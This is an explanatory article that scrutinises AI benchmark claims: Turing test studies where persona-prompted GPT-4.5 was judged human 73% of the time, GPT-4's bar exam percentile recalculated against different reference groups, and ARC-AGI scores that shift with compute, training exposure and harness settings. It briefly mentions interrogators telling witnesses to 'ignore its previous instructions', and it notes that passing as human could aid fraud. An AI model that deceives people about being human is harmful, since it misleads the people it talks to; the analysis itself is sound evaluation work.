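Most recent claims of a pass go back to experiments by Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at UC San Diego. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they put GPT-4 on a public website and tested many prompts, the written instructions for how the model should behave. With the best prompt, people judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real humans.

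Jones and Bergen used a version of an earlier prompt in a controlled experiment in 2024. They told GPT-4 to be a young person who wrote briefly, used slang, made occasional spelling mistakes and didn't take the game very seriously. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and randomly split them into five groups. One group acted as human witnesses, and each of the other four questioned one kind of witness: GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a person. Every interrogator had one five-minute conversation with one witness, then said whether it was a human or an AI, how confident they were, and why.

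Before collecting data, the researchers preregistered, or put on record, their predictions that interrogators would spot ELIZA but do no better than chance with GPT-4. They included ELIZA as a check, since failing to spot it would suggest that interrogators were guessing or very gullible.

Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50% and ELIZA 22%. GPT-4 therefore passed by the 50% standard, but interrogators judged real people to be human significantly more often, 67% of the time. If half the witnesses had been people and half GPT-4, interrogators would have been right about 67% of the people and 46% of the machines, or roughly 57% overall. That is only a little better than guessing, but it means the paper's title slightly overstates the result.

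The researchers seem to have become more cautious about claiming a pass. In the 2024 version, they said the results provided the first robust demonstration of a pass in the two-player game. The conference version, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), adds "on some interpretations" to the start of that sentence. By then they had also repeated the experiment with undergraduates and the newer GPT-4o, which students judged to be human 77% of the time, compared with 71% for real people.

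### A person and a machine side by side

With only one witness, the verdict depends partly on how suspicious the interrogator is. Someone who expects bots everywhere, for example, will call many people machines. Turing's three-party game mostly removes this problem because the interrogator knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human and has to choose between them.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported two three-party experiments that March. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published them in May 2026, with a third experiment added, as Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The first two experiments worked like this:

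- The participants were 126 UC San Diego undergraduates and, in a separate run, 158 Prolific workers. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness.
- In each round the interrogator chatted with a person and an AI on a split screen for up to five minutes, then picked the human and gave a confidence rating and a reason.
- Over their four rounds, interrogators met GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, both with a persona prompt, then one of those two models without the persona, and either ELIZA or GPT-4o without the persona.

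The persona was an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without the persona, the prompt still told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the game's instructions and recent news.

After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes. The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI as the human.

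| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The 30% rule looks even weaker in this experiment, because ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, nearly met it. Prolific workers judged ELIZA, rather than a real person, to be the human 27% of the time.

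Jones and Bergen preregistered their own standard, that interrogators should do no better than chance against a model while still spotting ELIZA. A known weakness of such a standard is that smaller experiments are more likely to find no significant difference from chance. For example, undergraduates picked LLaMa as the human in 49 of 108 games (95% interval about 36% to 55%), so they might really be able to identify the human against it more than 60% of the time. GPT-4.5's result doesn't have this weakness, because interrogators picked it in 185 of 254 games (95% interval about 67% to 78%), far above chance.

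Rahimov and colleagues, writing about an earlier experiment, argue that a machine can't seem more human than a human, and that any score above 50% for the machine means something is wrong with the test. Jones and Bergen reply that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a human, and real people differ in how well they fit it. Perhaps the human witnesses would have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had also told them to play an introverted 19-year-old.

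Jones and Bergen's explanation is more convincing. Still, a 73% score isn't quite indistinguishability. An interrogator who reversed every verdict in the GPT-4.5 rounds would have identified the human 73% of the time, so the conversations did contain clues, but interrogators drew the wrong conclusions from them. They got no feedback between rounds, so they had no way to find this out.

### Longer conversations and better judges

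Five minutes is a short time to question two witnesses. In the third experiment, Jones and Bergen had 205 new Prolific participants talk for 15 minutes, which raised the median to 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators picked GPT-5 over the real person as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

Both models therefore passed again. LLaMa's score among Prolific workers had been 65% with the shorter limit, so the extra time may have helped the interrogators a little, but a drop of that size could easily be due to chance. GPT-5's lower score is even harder to interpret because the model changed along with the time limit.

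Older models did far worse in some other three-party tests. Rahimov and colleagues describe one with no time limit, in which interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time, and a seven-minute test on WhatsApp, in which they identified ChatGPT-4 in 9 of 10 games. Rahimov's team attributes the first result to the extra time. But the models and prompts also differed from Jones and Bergen's, and GPT-4o without a persona did as badly as ELIZA in five minutes, so the extra time may have had little effect.

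Rahimov and colleagues also ran their own experiment on test conditions, using the same small model, Llama 3.2 1B, in two versions of the test. In the simple version, participants chatted with the AI for two minutes and then said whether it was a human or an AI. In the stricter version, they had five minutes with a person and the AI side by side, had to pass a short quiz on the instructions, and earned a bonus if they chose correctly. The human witness earned the bonus too, which gave them a reason to help. When the model was prompted to act human, participants were right 44% of the time in the simple version (18 of 41) and 71% in the stricter one (22 of 31). Without that prompt, they were right 68% of the time in the simple version and 93% in the stricter one.

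So test conditions can decide whether a model passes, which matters for forecasting questions that depend on a Turing test pass. But this experiment changed the time, format and rewards together, so we can't tell which changes helped. It also provides little evidence about GPT-4.5, since Llama 3.2 1B has about one four-hundredth as many parameters as the LLaMa model that Jones and Bergen used. Llama 3.2 1B still fooled 29% of interrogators in the stricter test.

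In the three-party experiments, people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no better at telling people from machines, though in the 2023 online test both knowledge and practice were associated with better detection. Neither experiment tested real experts, and Jones and Bergen leave that to future work, along with the effects of bonuses and training. Experts may also overrate themselves. According to Warwick and Shah, an Oxford philosophy professor and his students took part in nine tests in 2008 and reported that telling people from machines had been easy, but they had correctly identified both witnesses in only five. Warwick and Shah have an interest in that account, though overconfidence would not be surprising.

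Shared background may be more useful than technical expertise for spotting the AI. The undergraduates, who could ask each other about campus life and current slang, were more accurate than the Prolific workers, but they still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over their fellow students 69% of the time.

### The persona prompt

GPT-4.5 scored 73% with the persona and 36% without it, so some of the credit could go to Jones and Bergen for working out what sort of person interrogators would believe in. They chose the prompt after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. This selection doesn't inflate the 73%, because they then tested the winning combinations on new participants. At the 2014 event, by contrast, the same 30 judges both picked out Eugene and supplied its score.

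Jones and Bergen reply that every program, including ELIZA, needs instructions from someone, and that a model with no prompt would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model, which would make the prompt unnecessary. These are good arguments that machines can pass as people, but weaker arguments that a model understands what makes people seem human. Bergen concedes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that takes.

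An experiment in Finland suggests that this gap may be closing. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own prompt by describing the experiment and asking for instructions that would make a language model a credible imitator. Its prompt described a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who wrote short, imperfect messages and sometimes forgot things, a persona much like Jones and Bergen's. The researchers didn't write any of the persona and added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. However, ChatGPT 5.2 could have learned the persona from published accounts of earlier Turing tests rather than working it out from scratch.

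Thirty-six people completed games in Finnish lasting between 30 and 100 minutes. Each question went to a person and the model, and the judge saw both answers together. Segersven and Henttonen had preregistered a prediction that judges would beat chance, because models have less Finnish in their training data and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the formal written language. Instead, 17 judges were right in their final verdicts, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The sample is small, and the true accuracy of judges who made a choice could be anywhere from about 35% to 68%, but the study is an independent replication in another language by researchers who expected the opposite result.

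It also shows how judges come to mistake signs of the model for signs of the human. In 23 of the 178 rounds of questions, judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of the human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times, because the model was usually the one writing colloquially. Judges who relied on what they knew of AI systems' habits and limits did better. Segersven and Henttonen also mention an earlier test among rock climbers, where a model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. Judges with relevant experience may still have an advantage, at least on some subjects.

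### Humanlikeness and intelligence

Critics such as Maudlin hold that good output alone never proves intelligence, and no score can refute that view. Jones and Bergen don't claim to refute it. In 2024 they wrote that the test gives at best some probabilistic support for intelligence.

The data suggest a more specific doubt about construct validity, which is that the test mostly doesn't measure knowledge or reasoning. GPT-4o knows far more than ELIZA and reasons far better, but without a persona it scored no higher. GPT-4.5 scored twice as high with a persona as without one, though the persona didn't improve its knowledge or reasoning.

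Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute three-party games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave most often for their verdicts were linguistic style (27%) and how the conversation flowed (23%). A gap in a witness's knowledge was one of the more accurate reasons for judging it human. Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because it was ruder than they expected an AI to be. Few interrogators said bizarre things or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Those who did were the most accurate, though they may have been better at the game anyway.

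Jones and Bergen now describe the test as a measure of humanlikeness. They had already written in 2023, when GPT-4 was still falling short of people, that intelligence in the narrow sense was not enough to pass, so their description does not appear to be an example of the AI effect, even though it comes after a pass. Their result is not trivial, because the machine had to be more convincing than a real person who was also trying to convince. A fraudster could use a model that can do this for 15 minutes, whether or not it thinks.

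### The 2014 and 2025 claims compared

The 2025 claim had far better evidence than the one for Eugene. GPT-4.5 played 254 games to Eugene's 30, and it won a game only if the interrogator chose it over a person. The study included ELIZA as a baseline, and its hypotheses were registered in advance. GPT-4.5 beat the stricter standard of 50% by a wide margin, while Eugene narrowly exceeded 30%.

Eugene's pass was the weaker claim, but it may have drawn more attention than GPT-4.5's. Techdirt's *No, A 'Supercomputer' Did NOT Pass The Turing Test* lists headlines announcing it from The Washington Post, NBC News, The Independent and many others. The backlash was also quick. Knight Science Journalism noted that The Verge had updated its headline and story by 9 June, the day after the university's announcement, and New Atlas (2014) reworded its story on 10 June. Béchard, by contrast, thought GPT-4.5's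 pass drew little attention.

This is weak evidence for a difference in attention. Techdirt collected its headlines to complain about them, and Béchard was giving one essayist's impression. Measuring the difference would require counting stories in the same outlets over equal periods after each announcement, as well as the second round of coverage that journal publication brought in May 2026. That round included Dolan's (2026) PsyPost article, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, which reported the 73% figure and explained that it depended on the persona prompt.

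Even a clear difference in the counts would be hard to interpret, because the experiments differed in novelty as well as quality. Eugene's result was presented as the first pass and was announced on the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. By the time Jones and Bergen reported their better experiment in 2025, many people had been talking to chatbots for two years, and Jones and Bergen had already announced one pass.

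## The bar exam score: one result recalculated

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI launched GPT-4 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. Passing means reaching a fixed mark, but a top 10% ranking depends on which test-takers are included in the comparison, and OpenAI did not say which it used.

### The exam and the 297 points

Most American states require lawyers to pass a bar exam before they can practise, and many use the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE). It takes 12 hours over two days and has three parts:

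- The Multistate Bar Exam has 200 multiple-choice questions and is worth 200 points.
- The Multistate Essay Exam has six essay questions and is worth 120 points.
- The Multistate Performance Test has two tasks, worth 80 points in all. Candidates write something a lawyer might write, such as a memo, using only the facts and law in a supplied file.

The bar exam is scored out of 400 points. Each state sets its own pass mark, between 260 and 273, and a strong result in one part can usually make up for a weak one in another.

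*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports the test of GPT-4. Katz and Bommarito are law professors, and their two co-authors worked at the legal AI company Casetext. According to LawNext (2023), Casetext had recently launched an AI legal assistant that ran on GPT-4, so it had an interest in a good result.

On an official full-length practice paper, GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with an average of 68% for students on the examiners' practice platform. For the written parts, the team used questions from the July 2022 exam and entered them one sub-question at a time, because GPT-4 gave fuller answers that way. Two of the authors graded the answers together and gave each part an average of 4.2 out of 6. That is 70% of the available points, or 84 for the essays and 56 for the performance test. With 157 for multiple choice,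 the total came to 297. ChatGPT, which ran on the older GPT-3.5, got 213 and failed.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 points on the bar exam. In its technical report, it explained how it had calculated GPT-4's percentiles on most other exams, but gave no source for the bar exam percentile. It could not have cited an official chart, because the examiners don't publish one. The most likely source is a footnote in the March 2023 draft of the Katz paper, which used an unnamed chart to put GPT-4 near the 90th percentile. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) identified the comparison group as the people who took the Illinois bar exam in February 2019.

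In a press release, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), Katz's university, Illinois Tech, announced that GPT-4 had scored 75 percent, above the 68 percent average and in the 90th percentile. The university did not say which test-takers the percentile referred to, and it presented the multiple-choice averages as if they covered the whole exam. Forbes reported in a headline that GPT-4 beat 90 percent of lawyers trying to pass the bar.

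### One score, four percentiles

Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT with a law degree, estimated GPT-4's percentile against other groups of test takers in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). The table shows his estimates, which assume that OpenAI's figure of 298 points is correct.

| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
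| February takers, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Most law graduates take the exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 people who took the exam in Illinois were repeaters. The median score on the chart was about 264 in February, compared with 282 in July. A score of 264 would fail in most states. GPT-4's score looks much better compared with the February group than with the July group.

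July takers also include repeaters, about 23% nationally. No chart covers first-time takers alone, so Martínez estimated their scores. He assumed the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 287.6, twice the first-timers' average on the multiple-choice half. He then calculated the spread that would produce New York's pass rate. His results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the mean, which is higher than about 62% of first-timers.

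The last row of the table is calculated from the same curve. Out of every 100 first-timers, about 31 score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62 score below GPT-4's 298. GPT-4 therefore outscored 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%. Martínez's abstract gives 48%, probably carried over from his 2023 draft, where he calculated the spread of scores differently.

These estimates are rougher than the ones from the Illinois charts, but no plausible error would bring the score back to the 90th percentile. With the same mean, that would require a standard deviation of about 8 points, less than a quarter of what Martínez found.

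All four rows can be true because each compares GPT-4 with a different group. First-time takers are the right group for comparing it with a typical new candidate, and those who passed are the right group for comparing it with newly qualified lawyers. February takers are the natural choice for hardly any question people were asking in 2023. OpenAI's report also called its percentiles conservative, which is hard to defend when the figure came from the group that gave GPT-4 the highest percentile of the four. But the comparison with people who passed is demanding by design, because it leaves out everyone who failed.

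Martínez's estimate of the 15th percentile for GPT-4's written work is probably a little too low. Martínez removed everyone with a written score below 135, half of the usual pass mark, but people can pass with weaker essays if their multiple-choice score is high. If scores on the two halves correlate at 0.7, for instance, GPT-4's written score would be at roughly the 20th percentile of people who passed, which is still far below its multiple-choice result.

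The recalculated percentiles still show that GPT-4 improved on its predecessor. GPT-3.5 was at about the 2nd percentile of first-time takers, and GPT-4 was 60 percentile points higher.

### The parts he repeated and the parts he doubted

Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test with 50 runs, and GPT-4 got 75.6% of the answers right, almost exactly the original figure. When he changed the prompt, GPT-4 got 70.9% with only a request to answer the question and 79.5% with worked examples. Those scores correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time takers, so the prompt's wording affected the percentile nearly as much as the choice of reference group did.

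He did not have the essays regraded, but he gave three reasons to doubt their score:

- Official graders follow a detailed guide for each question. Katz and colleagues compared GPT-4's essays with "representative good answers" from Maryland, which come from people who passed but don't have published scores.
- Official graders train for the job. The two authors were legal experts but did not report any training in bar exam grading.
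- Official graders first mark 30 sample essays without knowing who wrote them and check that they agree. The two authors knew which answers were GPT-4's, though they also asked other lawyers to grade selected samples, and those lawyers gave equal or higher marks.

The conversion into points raises another doubt. Bar examiners scale essay marks to match the spread of multiple-choice scores, but the 84 and 56 points look like simple proportions of the maximum. The official score might therefore have differed from the reported one even if the essays had been graded perfectly.

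GPT-4's results on other writing exams also made Martínez suspicious of its bar essay score. It scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on an English literature exam for high-school students, no better than GPT-3.5. If its bar essays deserved nine fewer points, its written work would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time takers.

None of this casts serious doubt on whether GPT-4 passed. It scored 28 points above the usual pass mark, so it would have failed only if its written score had dropped from 140 to below 112, around the 4th percentile of first-time takers. Martínez agreed that the grading would have to be wildly wrong for that to happen.

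### The authors' reply

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th-percentile figure. They called it conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have harmed law students' learning. Neither argument addresses the objection that February takers are the wrong comparison group. The July chart that Martínez used, from 2018, also predated the pandemic, and a higher essay score would improve GPT-4's rank in every group.

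They also promised to correct "points of confusion" in the final version. That version cites Martínez's draft, and its abstract gives the score and the pass but no percentile. Leaving out the percentile seems right. GPT-4 passed and did far better than GPT-3.5, but the claim that it scored in the top 10% of test-takers holds only for a February group, and its exact score on the written parts is uncertain.

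### How far the correction travelled

Martínez posted his draft on 18 May 2023, about nine weeks after the launch. Nobody seems to have counted the news stories that carried each figure, so there is no good measure of how much more widely the first one spread. By July 2026 the draft had 2,283 downloads and 31,000 abstract views, according to its page on the research-sharing site SSRN. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, an earlier paper by Bommarito and Katz, is the closest comparison, with 8,441 downloads and 51,403 views, but the comparison is rough because that paper covers a different model, GPT-3.5.

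The trade press had covered the first claim, as in ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. Reuters reported the critique within two weeks of its posting. More coverage followed in 2024 after a journal published the critique, and some of it introduced new mistakes. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* said the 15th percentile for essays was relative to first-time takers, when it was relative only to those who passed. Tech Brew (2024) wrongly called the 297 a multiple-choice score and noted that OpenAI declined to comment.

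Researchers cited the critique unevenly. By June 2024, an Altmetric page for the article listed 14 publications citing it. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), which trains small models on bar questions, gives both the original claim and the correction. But *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) repeats that GPT-4 reached the top 10%, nearly two years after Martínez posted his draft. Two papers are too few to show how common either practice is.

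### Legal exams since GPT-4

GPT-4's result is now mainly of historical interest, because models now commonly pass. The newer results below come from other countries' exams and from legal benchmarks, so they can't be placed on the UBE's 400-point scale. In *GreekBarBench* (2025), which uses written questions from the Greek bar exam, only the two smallest models fell below the pass mark. All the models were weakest at citing the right articles of law.

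*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scores on all four of the Indian objective exams it took. But on three written papers from the exam for advocates at India's Supreme Court, five lawyers each gave the human's answers a total 9 to 50 points higher than Gemini's.

*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes a small open model that scored 129 on Japan's 2024 bar exam with the help of a search system, compared with about 115 to 118 for OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Commercial products with search scored 160 to 169. Across the two exam years tested, the small model earned 87% of the civil-law points but only 49% in constitutional law, close to the 40% minimum for a subject. The UBE generally has no such minimum, so a UBE total can hide a gap like this.

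The weakness in written answers may also be disappearing. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a study in which 16 professors answered 40 contract-law questions and then graded answers without knowing who or what had written them. The AI answers won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons.

Comparing people with models on written exams is still difficult, however. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from law school exams, warns against making this comparison on its open questions. Students write briefly because they are short of time. The AI grader's instructions were also designed for AI answers, so its marks match experts' marks less closely when the answers are human.

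### Passing the exam and doing the job

A correct score would still be fairly weak evidence of how well a model can do legal work. The UBE covers general principles, not the law of any particular state, and lawyers' daily work doesn't consist of answering multiple-choice questions. Martínez also argues that a model effectively takes an open-book exam, because its training included so much legal text. OpenAI reported finding none of the exam's questions in GPT-4's training data, but that check doesn't address this broader point.

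The percentile is a particularly poor guide to skill because candidates gain almost nothing by scoring above the pass mark. In *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024), Martínez compares them to army recruits who must run a mile in seven minutes and have little reason to train for a faster time. Outscoring these candidates doesn't show that a model could outperform them if they were aiming for the highest score.

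The best counterargument is the performance test, which does resemble legal work. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to struggle with it, because candidates must ignore the real law they know and use only the file they are given, but they were surprised by the quality of its answers. However, they tested it on only two tasks. They also warned that GPT-4 could invent sources and misread facts, and recommended that people keep checking its work.

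Newer benchmarks test longer assignments, and they can rank models very differently from question-and-answer tests. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* shows that in October 2026 the top three models on LegalBench, a set of short legal reasoning tasks, all scored about 88%, within 0.3 percentage points of each other. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) compared five smaller models on LegalBench and on an agent benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey. Google's Gemma 4 31B came first on LegalBench with 83.1% and last on Harvey's benchmark with 34.2%, less than half the leading model's score.

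## ARC results: the same model scored under different conditions

GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam depended on which test-takers were in the comparison group. Scores on ARC, the series of puzzle tests that François Chollet began in 2019, have depended more on how testers ran the model. The same model has scored much higher when testers gave it more computing power or let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next.

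### What Chollet wanted to measure

Chollet argued that a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, regardless of what it can already do. Such a test needs problems that nobody can practise for. In the first version of his test, now called ARC-AGI-1, each task has its own rule, and the test-taker sees only a few examples of it. Each example is a before-and-after pair of grids, with up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use only basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry, so knowing a lot about the world doesn't help.

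Here is a made-up task in the same format, where G is a green cell, Y is yellow and a dot is black:

```
Example 1             Example 2
before    after       before           after
G G G     G G G       G G G . G G G    G G G . G G G
G . G     G Y G       G . G . G . .    G Y G . G . .
G G G     G G G       G G G . G G G    G G G . G G G

New grid
G G G G . G G
G . . G . G .
G G G G . G G
```

Black cells turn yellow if a green outline completely surrounds them. In the new grid, the two cells inside the left-hand rectangle turn yellow and nothing else changes.

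People find these tasks easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every one. Language models did very badly for years, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. But some of the tasks could be solved by brute-force search, which was not the ability Chollet meant to test. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations, and Chollet later put the limit of this approach at about 50%.

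### o3 and the price of a higher score

In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on 100 tasks that ARC Prize had never published. With about 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5%. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks and said all intuitions about AI's abilities would need updating.

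One argument was about cost, which ARC Prize had to estimate because o3 was not yet on sale. It has since revised the estimate twice, most recently to about $26 per task for the lower score and $4,560 for the higher one. A person would do a task for about $5. The extra computing power added 12 percentage points, or about 1.6 points each time it doubled. Cost matters more here than on most tests because Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency, so an expensive solution counts for less by his standard. He correctly expected the cost to fall quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for $2.33 a task.

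The other argument was about training. OpenAI said it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of ARC's public training tasks. Those tasks were meant for training, and the 100 test tasks had different rules. But training on hundreds of ARC puzzles exposes a model to the format and the kinds of rule in the test, so the problems are not entirely new to it. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training and could not say how much it had helped.

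OpenAI had not trained the o3 it released in April 2025 directly on ARC. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 53% at medium effort, far below the earlier model's 75.7%. The drop can't be attributed to training alone, because the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and with less computing power available. At high effort it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard because the answers that came back first tended to be for the easier tasks.

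### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as the original ARC test but harder rules, often with several steps, and an average task takes a person about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. At least two members of the public solved each task. Chollet had guessed that o3 might score under 30%, and the released o3 scored under 3%.

Scores then rose quickly:

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
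| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | 2.9% |
| November 2025 | Winner of ARC Prize's open competition | 24% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.1% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% |

The competition winner ran on a small budget of about $0.20 per task, so its 24% was not the highest score possible at the time.

ARC Prize doubts that all of this rise reflects better reasoning. Its paper on the next test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how a developer could beat a test even when its tasks are private. A model writes thousands or millions of similar puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the ones that worked, until little in the private tasks is new to it. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the first two tests, intentionally or not. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3, which used ARC's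 numbering of colours in its reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering.

That shows Gemini had seen ARC material, which is unsurprising because the data was public and thousands of people had worked on it, but it doesn't show how many points the exposure added. ARC Prize also credits the two tests with detecting a real advance, the arrival of models that reason before they answer, which has since made AI coding tools widely useful.

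### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing moves until the player does, so quick reflexes don't help. ARC Prize published 25 of the games. It uses 55 "semi-private" ones to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition.

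The score depends on how many actions the AI takes. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions in its human baseline by the number the AI took, then squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it gets (10/20)² = 25% for that level. If it takes 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more, with level 2 weighted twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on.

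Suppose an AI plays a game with five levels. It matches the baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and never finishes levels 4 and 5. The weights add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, so its score is

(1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 25% + 4 × 0% + 5 × 0%) / 15 = 15%.

It finished three of the five levels but scored only 15%. A score on ARC-AGI-3 can therefore be much lower than the percentage of games a model solved.

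In spring 2026, ARC Prize changed the human baseline for each level from the second-best performance to the median among people who finished the level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives luck as the main reason. In at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest solution, so a single lucky player could set a standard that others had no fair chance of meeting. ARC Prize also raised the maximum efficiency score a model can earn on a single level, so that a strong player could make up for one weak level.

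ARC Prize estimated the effect at about half a percentage point. That may understate the change's effect on later models, because the best models at the time scored under 1%. If the second-best player took 20 actions and the median player took 30, an AI that took 30 would have scored 44% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. Still, ARC Prize made the change months before any model came close to human scores, so it can't have been a response to such a result.

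### How humans can solve 100% and score 48%

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI used ARC Prize's records of human play to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public ones. Both can be true because the first figure is the share of games that humans can solve, and the second is the average tester's score.

The 100% means that at least two people completed each game, usually out of about ten who tried. No single person had to complete them all. In ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games, players completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players completed the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 completed one of the hardest. The 48% is a score under the efficiency formula, which gives partial credit for finishing a game's early levels and deducts credit for using more actions than the baseline.

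The baseline excludes people who didn't finish a level. If only four of ten people finish, the standard is the median of those four. A model that scores 100% has therefore matched the typical successful player on every level, which is well above how the average person did.

The testers also earned nothing extra for saving actions. ARC Prize paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed, which gave them a reason to hurry and to experiment freely. Some restarted levels anyway to solve them more efficiently, but the baseline is probably easier to beat than one set by people paid to use fewer actions. The models had no such incentive either because, according to OpenAI, they aren't told how they will be scored.

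### The harness dispute

When ARC Prize launched the test, it wanted to keep the harness, the software around the model, as simple as possible because it had seen how much a specially built one could do. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another it scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers had built the harness around three of the public games, and ARC Prize concluded that such a score mostly reflects the ingenuity of the people who built the harness. ARC Prize also had the extreme example of a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves.

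Official tests therefore used one plain interface for every model. After each move, the interface carried the model's visible reply into the next turn, so the model could leave notes for itself. Frontier models, the most capable ones available, scored between 0.1% and 0.5% at launch.

Even this plain interface affected models differently. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT and Gemini models tended to reply with only a move, such as "ACTION1", leaving themselves no notes. In June ARC Prize changed the prompt to say explicitly that the model could carry notes forward. It didn't retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000. OpenAI's very low scores from the spring may therefore be partly due to the old prompt.

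By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, but Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%. OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that a model which had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple games. They looked at its attempts and found two causes in the harness, which they describe in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026):

- The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and any notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.
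- Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. Sol then lost its early moves as well.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI changed both settings for the final comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from each.

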